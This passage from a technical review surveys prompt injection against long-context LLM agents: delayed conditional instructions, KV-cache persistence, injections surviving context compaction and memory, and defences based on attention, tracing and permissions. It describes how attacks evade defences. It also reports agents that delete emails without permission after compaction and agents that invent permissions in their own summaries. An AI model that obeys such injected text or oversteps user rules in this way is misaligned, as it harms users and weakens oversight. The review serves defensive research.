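The influence therefore reached models that had never read the original input, and it became more visible as it spread. In at least 25 runs, the third agent's output reflected the injected content although the second agent's had not. The influence may have passed through text that the judge considered clean or through a tool registry that the agents shared, so repetition may not be the only explanation. Still, the result is consistent with two earlier findings. One LLaMA copy took on the other's instruction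 from its messages alone, and in Russinovich's tests a model quoted an injected sentence in its reasoning before adopting it.

### Instructions that wait

An injected instruction can be conditional, taking effect only after some later event. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have already used such delayed instructions against systems that stop an agent from changing its plan while it reads untrusted data.

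*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compared conditional instructions with plain commands in 896 matched pairs. The two instructions in each pair had the same harmful goal and appeared in the same document. On the first turn, the agent read the document while carrying out a harmless request. On the second, the user sent a harmless message that met the condition. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the harmful tool call in the simulated environment.

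| Model | Conditional, turn 2 | Conditional, turn 1 | Plain command, turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 33.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 17.1% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Conditional instructions succeeded 16.5% of the time on average across the seven models, compared with 2.4% for plain commands. Plain commands never succeeded on the second turn, so having another chance doesn't by itself explain the conditional instructions' higher success rate. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that often acted before the condition was met, and it seems to follow injected text fairly indiscriminately.

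The gap was much wider in nine production agents, including Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Conditional instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, and plain commands in at most 3%. With only 30 trials per agent, the true rate for the agent at 43% could be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Several agents ran on small or fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the results don't show how the strongest models would behave. The attacks and tasks differed from those in the matched pairs, which makes the two sets of rates hard to compare.

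A model that refuses a plain command may carry it out a turn later if it is phrased as a conditional instruction, because the conditional requires no action when the model first reads it and so gives it nothing to refuse. A plain command may also draw an explicit refusal, which stays in the context and could make later obedience less likely. The researchers didn't separate these effects. They also tested a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in outside data. It resisted all the plain commands but carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones, always on the second turn. They argue that by then the text was part of the conversation's history, which the model had been trained to trust.

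The wait in all these tests was a single turn, so they don't show whether an instruction can lie dormant for fifty turns and a hundred thousand tokens.

### Attention only at the moment of use

An input can have a lasting influence without holding the model's attention the whole time. An instruction that takes effect when a condition is met needs attention at that point, but can receive almost none before then. The fourth of the five premises, that the input keeps its share of attention as the context grows, is therefore stronger than an attacker needs.

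The share formula shows how sudden the change could be. Suppose a hidden note of 100 tokens sits among 100,000 others. While the user asks about flights, the note's logits are no higher than those of ordinary text, and it gets 0.1% of a head's attention. Then the user writes something that matches the note's condition. If the queries from these new tokens raise the note's lead over the other text to 8, its share jumps to 75%. If that happened on one turn in forty, the note's average share over the session would be about 2%, and someone who looked only at the average would not suspect that the note had determined a reply.

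Dilution still matters at that moment, since the note needs a lead of 6.9 to get half the attention, but it needs that lead only briefly.

No one measured attention in the experiments on conditional instructions, so this is only a possible mechanism. On Grok-4.20, the success rate ranged from 2% to 60% depending on the kind of condition. This could happen if some user messages match the stored instruction much better than others, but also if the model treats some conditions as more plausible.

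Trusted instructions work the same way. A model doesn't need to attend to a developer's rule about refunds for most of a session, as long as it does so when a customer asks for a refund.

### Traces in the KV cache

Some systems save memory by dropping an input from the context while keeping the cached keys and values of the tokens that followed it. The model computed these keys and values while the input was still in the context, so they may carry traces of it, much like the relay in Xiang's theorem. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, 2026) tested whether such traces can steer a model. They altered images too slightly for a person to notice, to try to make Qwen3-VL-8B recommend a particular stock, political party, car or phone when the user later asked for advice.

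An ordinary attack image had no effect once the researchers blocked attention to it, so this kind of persistence is not the default. With images they had optimised to persist, the model still gave the attacker's answer in roughly 80% to 90% of conversations about stocks and parties and 40% to 60% of those about cars and phones.

The effect weakened slowly with distance. In conversations of 100 turns and up to about 41,000 tokens, 85% of the images in the strongest configuration still worked, compared with 50% of images prepared for shorter conversations. Those figures count only the best of three versions of each image. Averaged over all versions, they were 42% and 23%.

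The influence was in the cached vectors, not in anything a person could have read in the conversation. Dobre and colleagues kept the text of a successful attack conversation and recomputed its cache with the unaltered image, and the model never gave the attacker's answer. In the reverse test, they combined the text of a harmless conversation with a cache computed from the attack image. The model then gave the attacker's answer in 57% or 92% of the cases where the original attack had worked, depending on how they had optimised the image.

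Xiang found that the traces of ordinary prompts faded over hundreds of tokens, but left open whether an optimised input would fade too. The influence of an optimised image can last for tens of thousands of tokens. However, the attacker needs full access to the model's weights, and Dobre and colleagues didn't test whether the images work on models they couldn't inspect. The evidence for text is thinner. A text-only model showed the same persistence, but the input consisted of optimised vectors that don't correspond to actual words, so nobody could put it on a web page. Dobre and colleagues also cite parallel work in which optimised real text had a similar effect in systems that reuse cached passages between requests.

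They then tried a form of compaction that replaces the conversation with a summary but keeps the summary's cached keys and values. The attack still succeeded in 89% of conversations if the image stayed visible until the model had written the summary, and in 70% if the model could see it only on the first turn. Both figures are again for the best of three images. The attack was counted as failing if the summary named the attacker's choice, so its measured success didn't depend on the summary stating that choice.

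Recurrent models such as Mamba keep a running state of fixed size instead of a cache. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that a short input can overwrite so much of this state that the model loses earlier content outright.

### What a summary keeps

Most popular agents carry over only text when they compact a session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes. The model has to compute a new cache for the summary, so a trace that existed only in the old cache should disappear. Dobre and colleagues didn't test this case, but their attack never worked when the cache was recomputed.

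An injected instruction can still survive context compaction if the summary includes it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied simulated banking tasks in which a tool result contained an attacker's account number. With Claude Code's default request for a summary, the summary kept the number in 26 of 40 cases. Adding harmless tool calls before or after the injection didn't lower that rate much. Once the number is in the summary, a long original session no longer dilutes it.

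Compaction can also make injected text look as if it came from the user. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. They tested the effect on Progent, a defence that uses a language model to set rules for which actions the agent may take, based on the user's latest message. Progent's new rules permitted the attacker's transfer in 17 of 30 cases when the summary was inserted as a user message, but in 0 of 28 when the identical summaries were inserted as tool results.

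In complete runs, attacks that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases afterwards, about as often as with no defence (33 of 100). GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries in those runs. Stronger models usually flagged an injected instruction as suspicious, and these warnings helped. Among summaries that kept the attacker's account number, the rules included it in 7 of 230 cases with a warning and 349 of 536 without one. But the stronger models rarely flagged an account number that appeared as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that no wording can make a system that sees only text treat a forged record differently from a genuine one by more than the two texts differ.

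The user's own rules are often lost in compaction, when a summary replaces the earlier conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. When the next message repeated the rule, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13.

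In the larger tests, summarising methods kept only 17% of such rules on average. Some of those tests exaggerate the problem. One set joined about 128 separate chats end to end, with the rule in the first message, and a sensible summary might well leave out a rule from an apparently unrelated conversation. But the loss was also large in real coding sessions, where no method kept more than 28.6% of the rules. Storing the rules in a separate list raised retention above 90% in the controlled tests.

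An attacker's account number survived in 65% of summaries in one study, and users' rules survived in 17% in the other. The tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison, but the way summaries are requested may explain a gap in this direction. Requests for summaries tend to call for exact names and numbers and for unfinished work, which would cover an account number but not a standing prohibition.

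A summary can steer a session even without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for permissions and restrictions that agents had invented when summarising their own work. In new test tasks, Qwen3-8B invented restrictions in 1.2% of summaries and permissions in 0.1%, while gpt-oss-20b invented restrictions in 2.4% and permissions in 1.3%. Chu then restarted agents from the same point with the invented sentences replaced by neutral ones. Replacing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Replacing invented restrictions had no clear effect in the main planned test, where agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 with the edited ones. The analysis of false permissions was not planned in advance, so the evidence is suggestive, but the drop in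 unauthorised actions is what one would expect if a model treats its own notes as authoritative.

### Memory and later sessions

Memory extends the same problem beyond the session, as in the marketing attempts Microsoft found. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a source had the authority to set a rule, whether the agent retained the rule in memory, and whether it applied the rule in a later decision. An agent can retain an injected rule without acting on it.

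In one experiment, agents read outside content containing injected rules. That content was removed, and the agents started a new session with an ordinary task. When an agent had retained the rule, it made the attacker's choice in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. In 56% of cases on average, it made that choice while also completing the task and showing no sign of anything unusual. These rates exclude cases in which the agent didn't retain the rule. Retention was also probably more likely than in everyday use, because the first task had asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

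In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated shopping, travel and finance tasks. On average, the agent stored the injected content 77% of the time, a later session loaded the stored content 86% of the time, and the agent then acted on it 65% of the time. All three steps succeeded in 42% of cases. In the shopping tasks, Llama-3.1-8B stored the content in 96% of cases but acted on only 40% of what it later loaded, while GLM-5.1 stored it in 37% of cases and acted on everything it loaded. The full attack succeeded slightly more often on GLM (35%) than on Llama (28%), although a test that checked only the memory would have made Llama look far more vulnerable.

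False facts had the highest success rate from start to finish, at 74%, and preferences the lowest, at 7%. This is nearly the reverse of the results from Llama-3.1-8B over ten turns, where preferences always lasted and false facts never took hold. Part of the difference may come from the kind of fact, since a model can use what it learned in training to reject a wrong claim about a famous landmark, but not one about a simulated shop's records. The tests also differed in how preferences reached the model. Within one conversation they were still in the context, whereas across sessions the agent had to store them and then retrieve them for a new task.

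A stored rule can also be conditional. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the injected rules sat in an agent's memory until the user asked for a related everyday task, such as creating a calendar event. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that such a rule may later enter the context as trusted guidance even though it came from an untrusted source. By then, the page that contained the rule may no longer be in the context, and the model needs to attend only to the line it saved.

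## Defences that act on attention

If an injected instruction has to draw attention in order to work, defenders can use that attention to find and delete the instruction, or change the model so that less attention reaches it. They can also increase the model's attention to the trusted instruction. Tests of these defences provide further evidence on premise 3, that a span's share of attention determines how far the model follows it.

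### Finding and deleting injected text

PISanitizer, the defence that Geng and colleagues built for long contexts, deliberately gets a model to obey the untrusted text. Under those conditions, an injected instruction should draw far more attention than plain information does. The defence has four steps:

1. A separate model, Llama-3.1-8B in the tests, reads the untrusted text with an instruction to do whatever the text says, and generates a single token.
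2. For each token of the text, the program averages the attention weights from the generated token over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest of these averages.
3. It smooths the scores along the text and joins nearby peaks into groups, because an instruction usually occupies a run of neighbouring tokens.
4. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. It then starts again, up to five times, in case there are several injections.

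The main model then does the user's task with the cleaned text. Geng and colleagues tested this on six tasks with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, including summarising reports and completing code. Without a defence, a strong handwritten attack succeeded in 27% to 97% of cases, depending on the task, and a machine-optimised one in 82% to 100%. With PISanitizer, neither succeeded in more than 2%. The cleaning also protected closed models, whose attention weights outsiders cannot read. On the code task, cleaning the text using Llama's attention weights cut the handwritten attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 73% to zero.

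When the user's own question replaced PISanitizer's instruction to obey the text, the model also attended to the passages that answered the question. PISanitizer deleted some of those passages, and the score for answers to harmless inputs fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

These results show that injected instructions draw unusual attention when a model is following them, but not that the attention causes the model to follow them, because deleting an instruction stops it from working whatever the mechanism is.

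*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao et al., 2025) describes a classifier trained to find injected tokens. The model first answers normally. For each input token, the classifier then takes the attention weights from up to 32 tokens of the reply, in every head. It learns during training which heads and reply tokens are most informative. The program averages the results over neighbouring tokens, and if more than five tokens in a row look injected, it reports an attack and deletes them.

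On five models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier distinguished attacked inputs from harmless ones with 98% to almost 100% accuracy. Deleting the flagged tokens reduced the attack success rate from 61–86% to at most 0.2%. On combinations of tasks that were absent from the training data, accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, depending on the model and the tasks.

### Gates on the attention heads

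Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, left the injected text in place and changed how much of it each head can read. Their software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template (the role tags and start marker). Each head has a small table of gates, one for every pair of labels. When the model updates a token, the gate $\gamma_j$, a number between zero and one, scales the weight of token $j$ before the weights are made to sum to one:

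$$w_j=\frac{\gamma_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_i \gamma_i\,e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the sink, 0.15 to a trusted instruction and 0.25 to an injected one. A gate of 0.1 on untrusted text, with the other gates fully open, changes these weights to 0.77, 0.19 and 0.03. This is equivalent to subtracting 2.3 from the injected instruction's logits. If every token has the same label, the gates cancel out and the model behaves as it would without them.

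The researchers trained the gates on pairs of replies to prompts that contained an injection, so that the model came to prefer the reply that followed the user's instructions. They left the rest of the model unchanged. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads with nine gates each, for a total of 46,080 trained parameters. SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model itself on the same data, trains 349 million.

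They then had another language model learn, by trial and error, to write injections that worked against a particular target. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attacker they found for each version.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The strongest attacker against the gates had trained against SecAlign. The attacker that trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b reached only a 3% success rate, probably because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn what worked. The low figures may therefore partly reflect a failure of the attackers' training method. A second kind of attack, which used full access to the model's weights, reached a 50% success rate against the gates but needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

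Because the gates act only through attention weights, this is stronger evidence for premise 3 than the deletion results. However, it doesn't separate the effect of attention from the effect of perceived role. The gates also control which tokens the injected tokens can attend to, which changes the injected tokens' internal vectors, and a role probe scored the injected text as less like the user's words in the gated model.

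Most heads learned to attend less to the untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model recognise attacks. They asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and point out any injected instructions. It pointed out 11% of them without gates, 28% with gates on only that minority, and 3% with all the gates, so the complete defence made the model less likely to warn the user.

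The gates preserved ordinary abilities better than SecAlign did. In three-turn conversations with a separate task on each turn, the undefended Llama completed at least 97% of the tasks, and the gated version nearly matched it. When the first turn contained untrusted text, the SecAlign version completed only 71% of tasks on the second turn and 82% on the third. It often kept answering an earlier request. This makes SecAlign a poor fit for long sessions, though its training used only single-turn examples, and Shilov and colleagues think more varied data would help.

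On AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks in changing environments, the gates almost halved the number of tasks that Llama completed. It completed 34% of the tasks without a defence, 42% with SecAlign and 18% with the gates. Attack success was lowest with the gates, at 1.4%.

The gates also work only on ordinary attention weights, so this kind of defence couldn't work in the layers of Kimi K3 that use a running state instead.

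### Strengthening the trusted instruction

A defence can also leave the untrusted text alone and raise the attention on the trusted instruction. Li and colleagues, who measured instruction drift in LLaMA2 conversations, proposed an early method called split-softmax in 2024. It increases the system prompt's share of attention after softmax and shrinks the other weights so that the total remains one. Shilov and colleagues describe two related methods, PASTA (2024), which steers attention towards text someone has selected, and InstABoost (2025), which steers it towards the tokens of an instruction.

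Xiang turned the bonus that had cancelled dilution in the earlier experiments into a correction of adjustable strength, which grows with the length of the session. When the model updates a token that can see $n$ tokens in total, it adds

$$s\,\ln\frac{n}{P}$$

to the logits of a prompt with $P$ tokens, where $s$ sets the strength. With $s=1$ and otherwise even attention, the prompt gets about half the attention at any length. With $s=0.5$, the share still falls, but more slowly.

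The share formula shows what the correction could do in a conflict. In the earlier example, the trusted and injected instructions have 100 tokens each and leads of 3 and 5, respectively. We now apply the boost only to the trusted one.

| Other tokens | Boost | Trusted instruction | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 7.5% | 55.3% |
| 10,000 | $s=0.5$ | 45.0% | 32.9% |
| 1,000,000 | None | 0.2% | 1.5% |
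| 1,000,000 | $s=0.5$ | 16.5% | 1.2% |

With the boost, the trusted instruction overtakes the injected one and pulls further ahead as the session grows.

Xiang tested the correction on instructions with no competing input. Qwen2.5-0.5B generated 2,048 tokens under a system prompt to answer only in French. A boost of $s=0.5$ raised the fraction of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fraction rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. In Pythia-160m, a boost of 0.5 raised perplexity on text unrelated to the prompt by only 2.6%, while the full correction raised it by 16.1%. Fitting a separate correction to each head more than doubled perplexity.

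As a side effect, the model starts to repeat its instructions in its output. This makes sense if attention to a text makes the model more likely to copy it as well as obey it. The repetition also puts a new copy of the instructions among the recent tokens, which might account for part of the improvement.

A constant boost of the same average size worked equally well for the 1.5B model and caused less echoing. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from the extra attention, not from increasing the boost with length. But outputs of 2,048 tokens are too short to settle this. The two corrections would differ much only at longer lengths, because the growing boost with $s=0.5$ would add another 3.1 to the prompt's logits between 2,048 tokens and a million.

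Gates and boosts both depend on software correctly labelling which tokens to trust, which becomes harder as a session goes on. Shilov and colleagues label the model's own output as trusted, so if the model quotes an injected instruction in its reasoning, the gates no longer restrict the copy. The same could happen when software inserts a summary as a user message after compaction, or loads a saved memory into a new session. A boost on all user messages would then strengthen an attacker's instruction that had been copied into the summary. To prevent this, the software would have to label as untrusted anything the model wrote based on untrusted text, which in a long session could be most of its output.

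### Tracing an output back to its source

Some defences start after the attack, when someone suspects that a reply is wrong. *AttnTrace* describes a method for finding the passages that caused the reply. The method splits the context into passages of 100 words and runs the model on the context and the reply together. Attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, so the method scores each passage by averaging the attention from the reply to the five tokens that receive the most.

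Several passages that promote the same answer also split the attention between them. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, they share the attention equally, so none can receive more than $1/m$ of it. Ten such tokens could receive at most 10% each, and a simple ranking might miss them. The program therefore repeats the scoring on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. If a sample contains only four of the ten tokens, the limit rises to 25%.

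The researchers inserted the same instruction five times into texts that averaged about 11,000 to 18,000 words. Across these texts, 96% to 99% of the program's five highest-ranked passages contained part of an injection. They included only 78% to 85% of all injected passages, because some instructions ran into a second passage, leaving more than five to find. The search took 19 to 44 seconds, compared with six to eleven minutes for the best earlier method, which removes passages and measures how the output changes. In another test, deleting the five highest-ranked passages reduced attack success from 57–86% to 1–3%.

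In one demonstration, a model recommended accepting an 18,350-word online paper that contained a hidden instruction. The program found the passage with the instruction in 36 seconds.

Using attention to trace a reply back to its source could be harder in a long session. If a hotel's web page shaped the model's third reply, and the fortieth reply built on the third, attention from the fortieth might lead only to the model's own earlier words. An investigator would then have to trace those words in turn, and couldn't reach the source if compaction had removed it.

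### How defences hold up in longer contexts

Phan and colleagues built one of the few tests that isolate the effect of length. They took 694 questions with short passages and had GPT-5.4-mini write more text on the same topic around the sentence that contained the answer. Each question therefore has a short passage and a long one, averaging 4,032 words, with the same answer sentence in both.

Their own defence, MINE, doesn't use attention. It splits the context into short passages of at least 50 characters, represents each one as a vector, and looks for the set that maximises

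$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-c^2)-0.4\,V$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity between the question and the average direction of the selected passages, and $V$ measures how widely the passages scatter around that direction. The first term rewards relevance, rising from 0.22 at $c=0.6$ to 0.83 at $c=0.9$. The second penalises passages that don't fit with the rest, and an injected instruction on an unrelated subject usually won't fit.

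The table gives average attack success rates on Llama-3.1-70B. The fixed attacks are five standard types, and the researchers designed the adaptive attack to get past MINE.

| Defence | Fixed, short | Fixed, long | Adaptive, short | Adaptive, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| Repeating the task after the text | 29% | 25% | 16% | 40% |
| Removing passages by clustering | 52% | 81% | 41% | 57% |
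| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% | 5% | 23% |

Text length had almost no effect on MINE under the fixed attacks but made the adaptive attack nearly five times as successful. Answer accuracy under the adaptive attack also fell, from 85% to 65%. MINE keeps 40 passages from the long texts and only five from the short ones, which may give injected passages more chances to be kept.

A warning before the untrusted text, telling the model not to follow instructions in it, became much less effective when the text was longer, with the success rate of fixed attacks rising from 43% to 81%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution, though they didn't measure attention. Repeating the task after the text worked about equally well against fixed attacks at both lengths, as one would expect if its position near the end protects it.

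Detectors can fail completely on long inputs. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Attention Tracker raised an alarm on every harmless text, and so did DataSentinel, which doesn't use attention. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, missed 50% to 99% of the attacks. Attention Tracker did better in the *AttnTrace* experiments, where the researchers set its threshold using attacks on long texts. It raised false alarms on 13% of the harmless texts there. Attention Tracker's poor transfer to agent tasks had already shown that a threshold or a set of heads chosen on one kind of text may not suit another.

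Detectors performed better when they were given only the three passages that AttnTrace had ranked highest. DataSentinel's false alarm rate fell from 100% to 6%, though it now missed up to 21% of the attacks. Attention Tracker's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95 for one simple attack. These results support the view that long inputs cause much of the detectors' error and that shortening the input can remove some of it.

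### False alarms and computing costs

On LLaMA3-8B, the classifier by Zhong and colleagues flagged 0.84% of harmless inputs. If the same rate applied to web pages, and one page in 124,000 contained an injection, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless pages for every real attack.

Deleting text limits the damage from such errors, because the user may lose a sentence rather than the whole page. PISanitizer deleted less than one token on average from harmless texts, but these were mostly papers, news, reports and encyclopaedia articles, which contain few instructions. A recipe, a repair manual or an email with a list of requests consists largely of instructions, which are what PISanitizer looks for. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing software, where the agent has to follow directions from an outside source.

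PromptLocate, a deletion defence that uses a detector to find injected text, lowered accuracy on a task of matching summaries to paragraphs from 100% to 27% even when there was no attack.

Reading attention weights takes a lot of memory and time because there are so many. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 heads, so a context of 30,000 tokens produces about 460 billion weights, which modern software normally avoids storing. PISanitizer needs only the weights from one generated token, about 31 million, and takes around 1.8 seconds to clean a text with thousands of tokens. Averaging the attention from a whole reply takes more memory. At 30,000 tokens, it used 74.8 gigabytes on the graphics processor, which AttnTrace's sampling reduced to 39.9. A delay of half a minute is acceptable when investigating an attack afterwards, but for an agent that reads a hundred pages in a session, these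 checks would take nearly an hour.

### Attackers who adapt

One benchmark's standard injections never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, even without a defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 97% of cases.

Attacks optimised by machine or tailored to a model's architecture have weakened fine-tuned defences the most. Geng and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Handwritten attacks never succeeded on two of the six tasks, and succeeded at most 58% of the time on the others. Machine-optimised attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, about as often as with no defence. A 2025 re-evaluation that tailored its attacks to the models' architecture also found fine-tuned defences much weaker than first reported.

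An attacker who knows that a defence measures attention can try to write an instruction that works without drawing much of it. This proved difficult in the *AttnTrace* experiments. The program found the injected passage in every successful attack, even though the researchers made the attacker's job easier by using attention from only one layer. When they altered the added text solely to reduce the attention it drew, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 28% in one version of the test and from 80% to 62% in the other. Premise 3 predicts these drops, but the changes may also have made the text harder to follow.

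PISanitizer was similarly resistant to adaptive attacks. Six attacks, some designed to stay inactive while the defence processed the text, succeeded in 35% to 82% of cases without it and in at most 4% with it. Geng and colleagues argue that attackers face a dilemma, because an instruction that a model is more likely to follow also draws more attention, which makes it easier to find.

The argument is plausible for instructions that take effect immediately. An instruction that waits for an event twenty turns later may give the reading model nothing to do and so draw little attention, and a detector for dormant instructions would have the same problem. The developers of the defences also ran the adaptive tests themselves, with a limited budget and only their own ideas for attacks. Damping the largest contributions hasn't been tested against an adaptive attacker.

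### Limits on what an agent may do

The defences above make a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, while limits on permissions restrict what happens if it does. Ordinary software outside the model checks each action before carrying it out, so the check doesn't depend on what the model attends to. If an agent that reads web pages has no tool for sending email, an injected instruction can't make it send any, however much attention the instruction receives.

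A fixed list of tools is often too crude, because the same agent may need to send email for one task but not another. CaMeL, as Geng and colleagues describe it, works out from the user's request which steps the task needs and how data should move between them, then enforces predefined security policies. If a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels, a note on one hotel's page can't add a step that forwards the traveller's passport details.

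The rules must come from a source the attacker can't influence. Progent's did not, and it failed when compaction put the attacker's account number into a user message. Saving to memory needs a rule too. If the software saved nothing while untrusted text was in the context, an attack would have one less way to reach later sessions, but some useful notes would be lost.

Geng and colleagues point out that precise policies are hard to write and that this approach doesn't suit tasks such as answering questions or summarising documents. In those tasks, the harm comes from the text of the reply, which the model is always allowed to produce. A captured model could still give a weak paper a high score or call the attacker's hotel the best in town. Permissions also can't prevent a bad choice among allowed actions. If the traveller has authorised the assistant to book any hotel under a certain price,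 it can book the attacker's hotel without breaking a rule.
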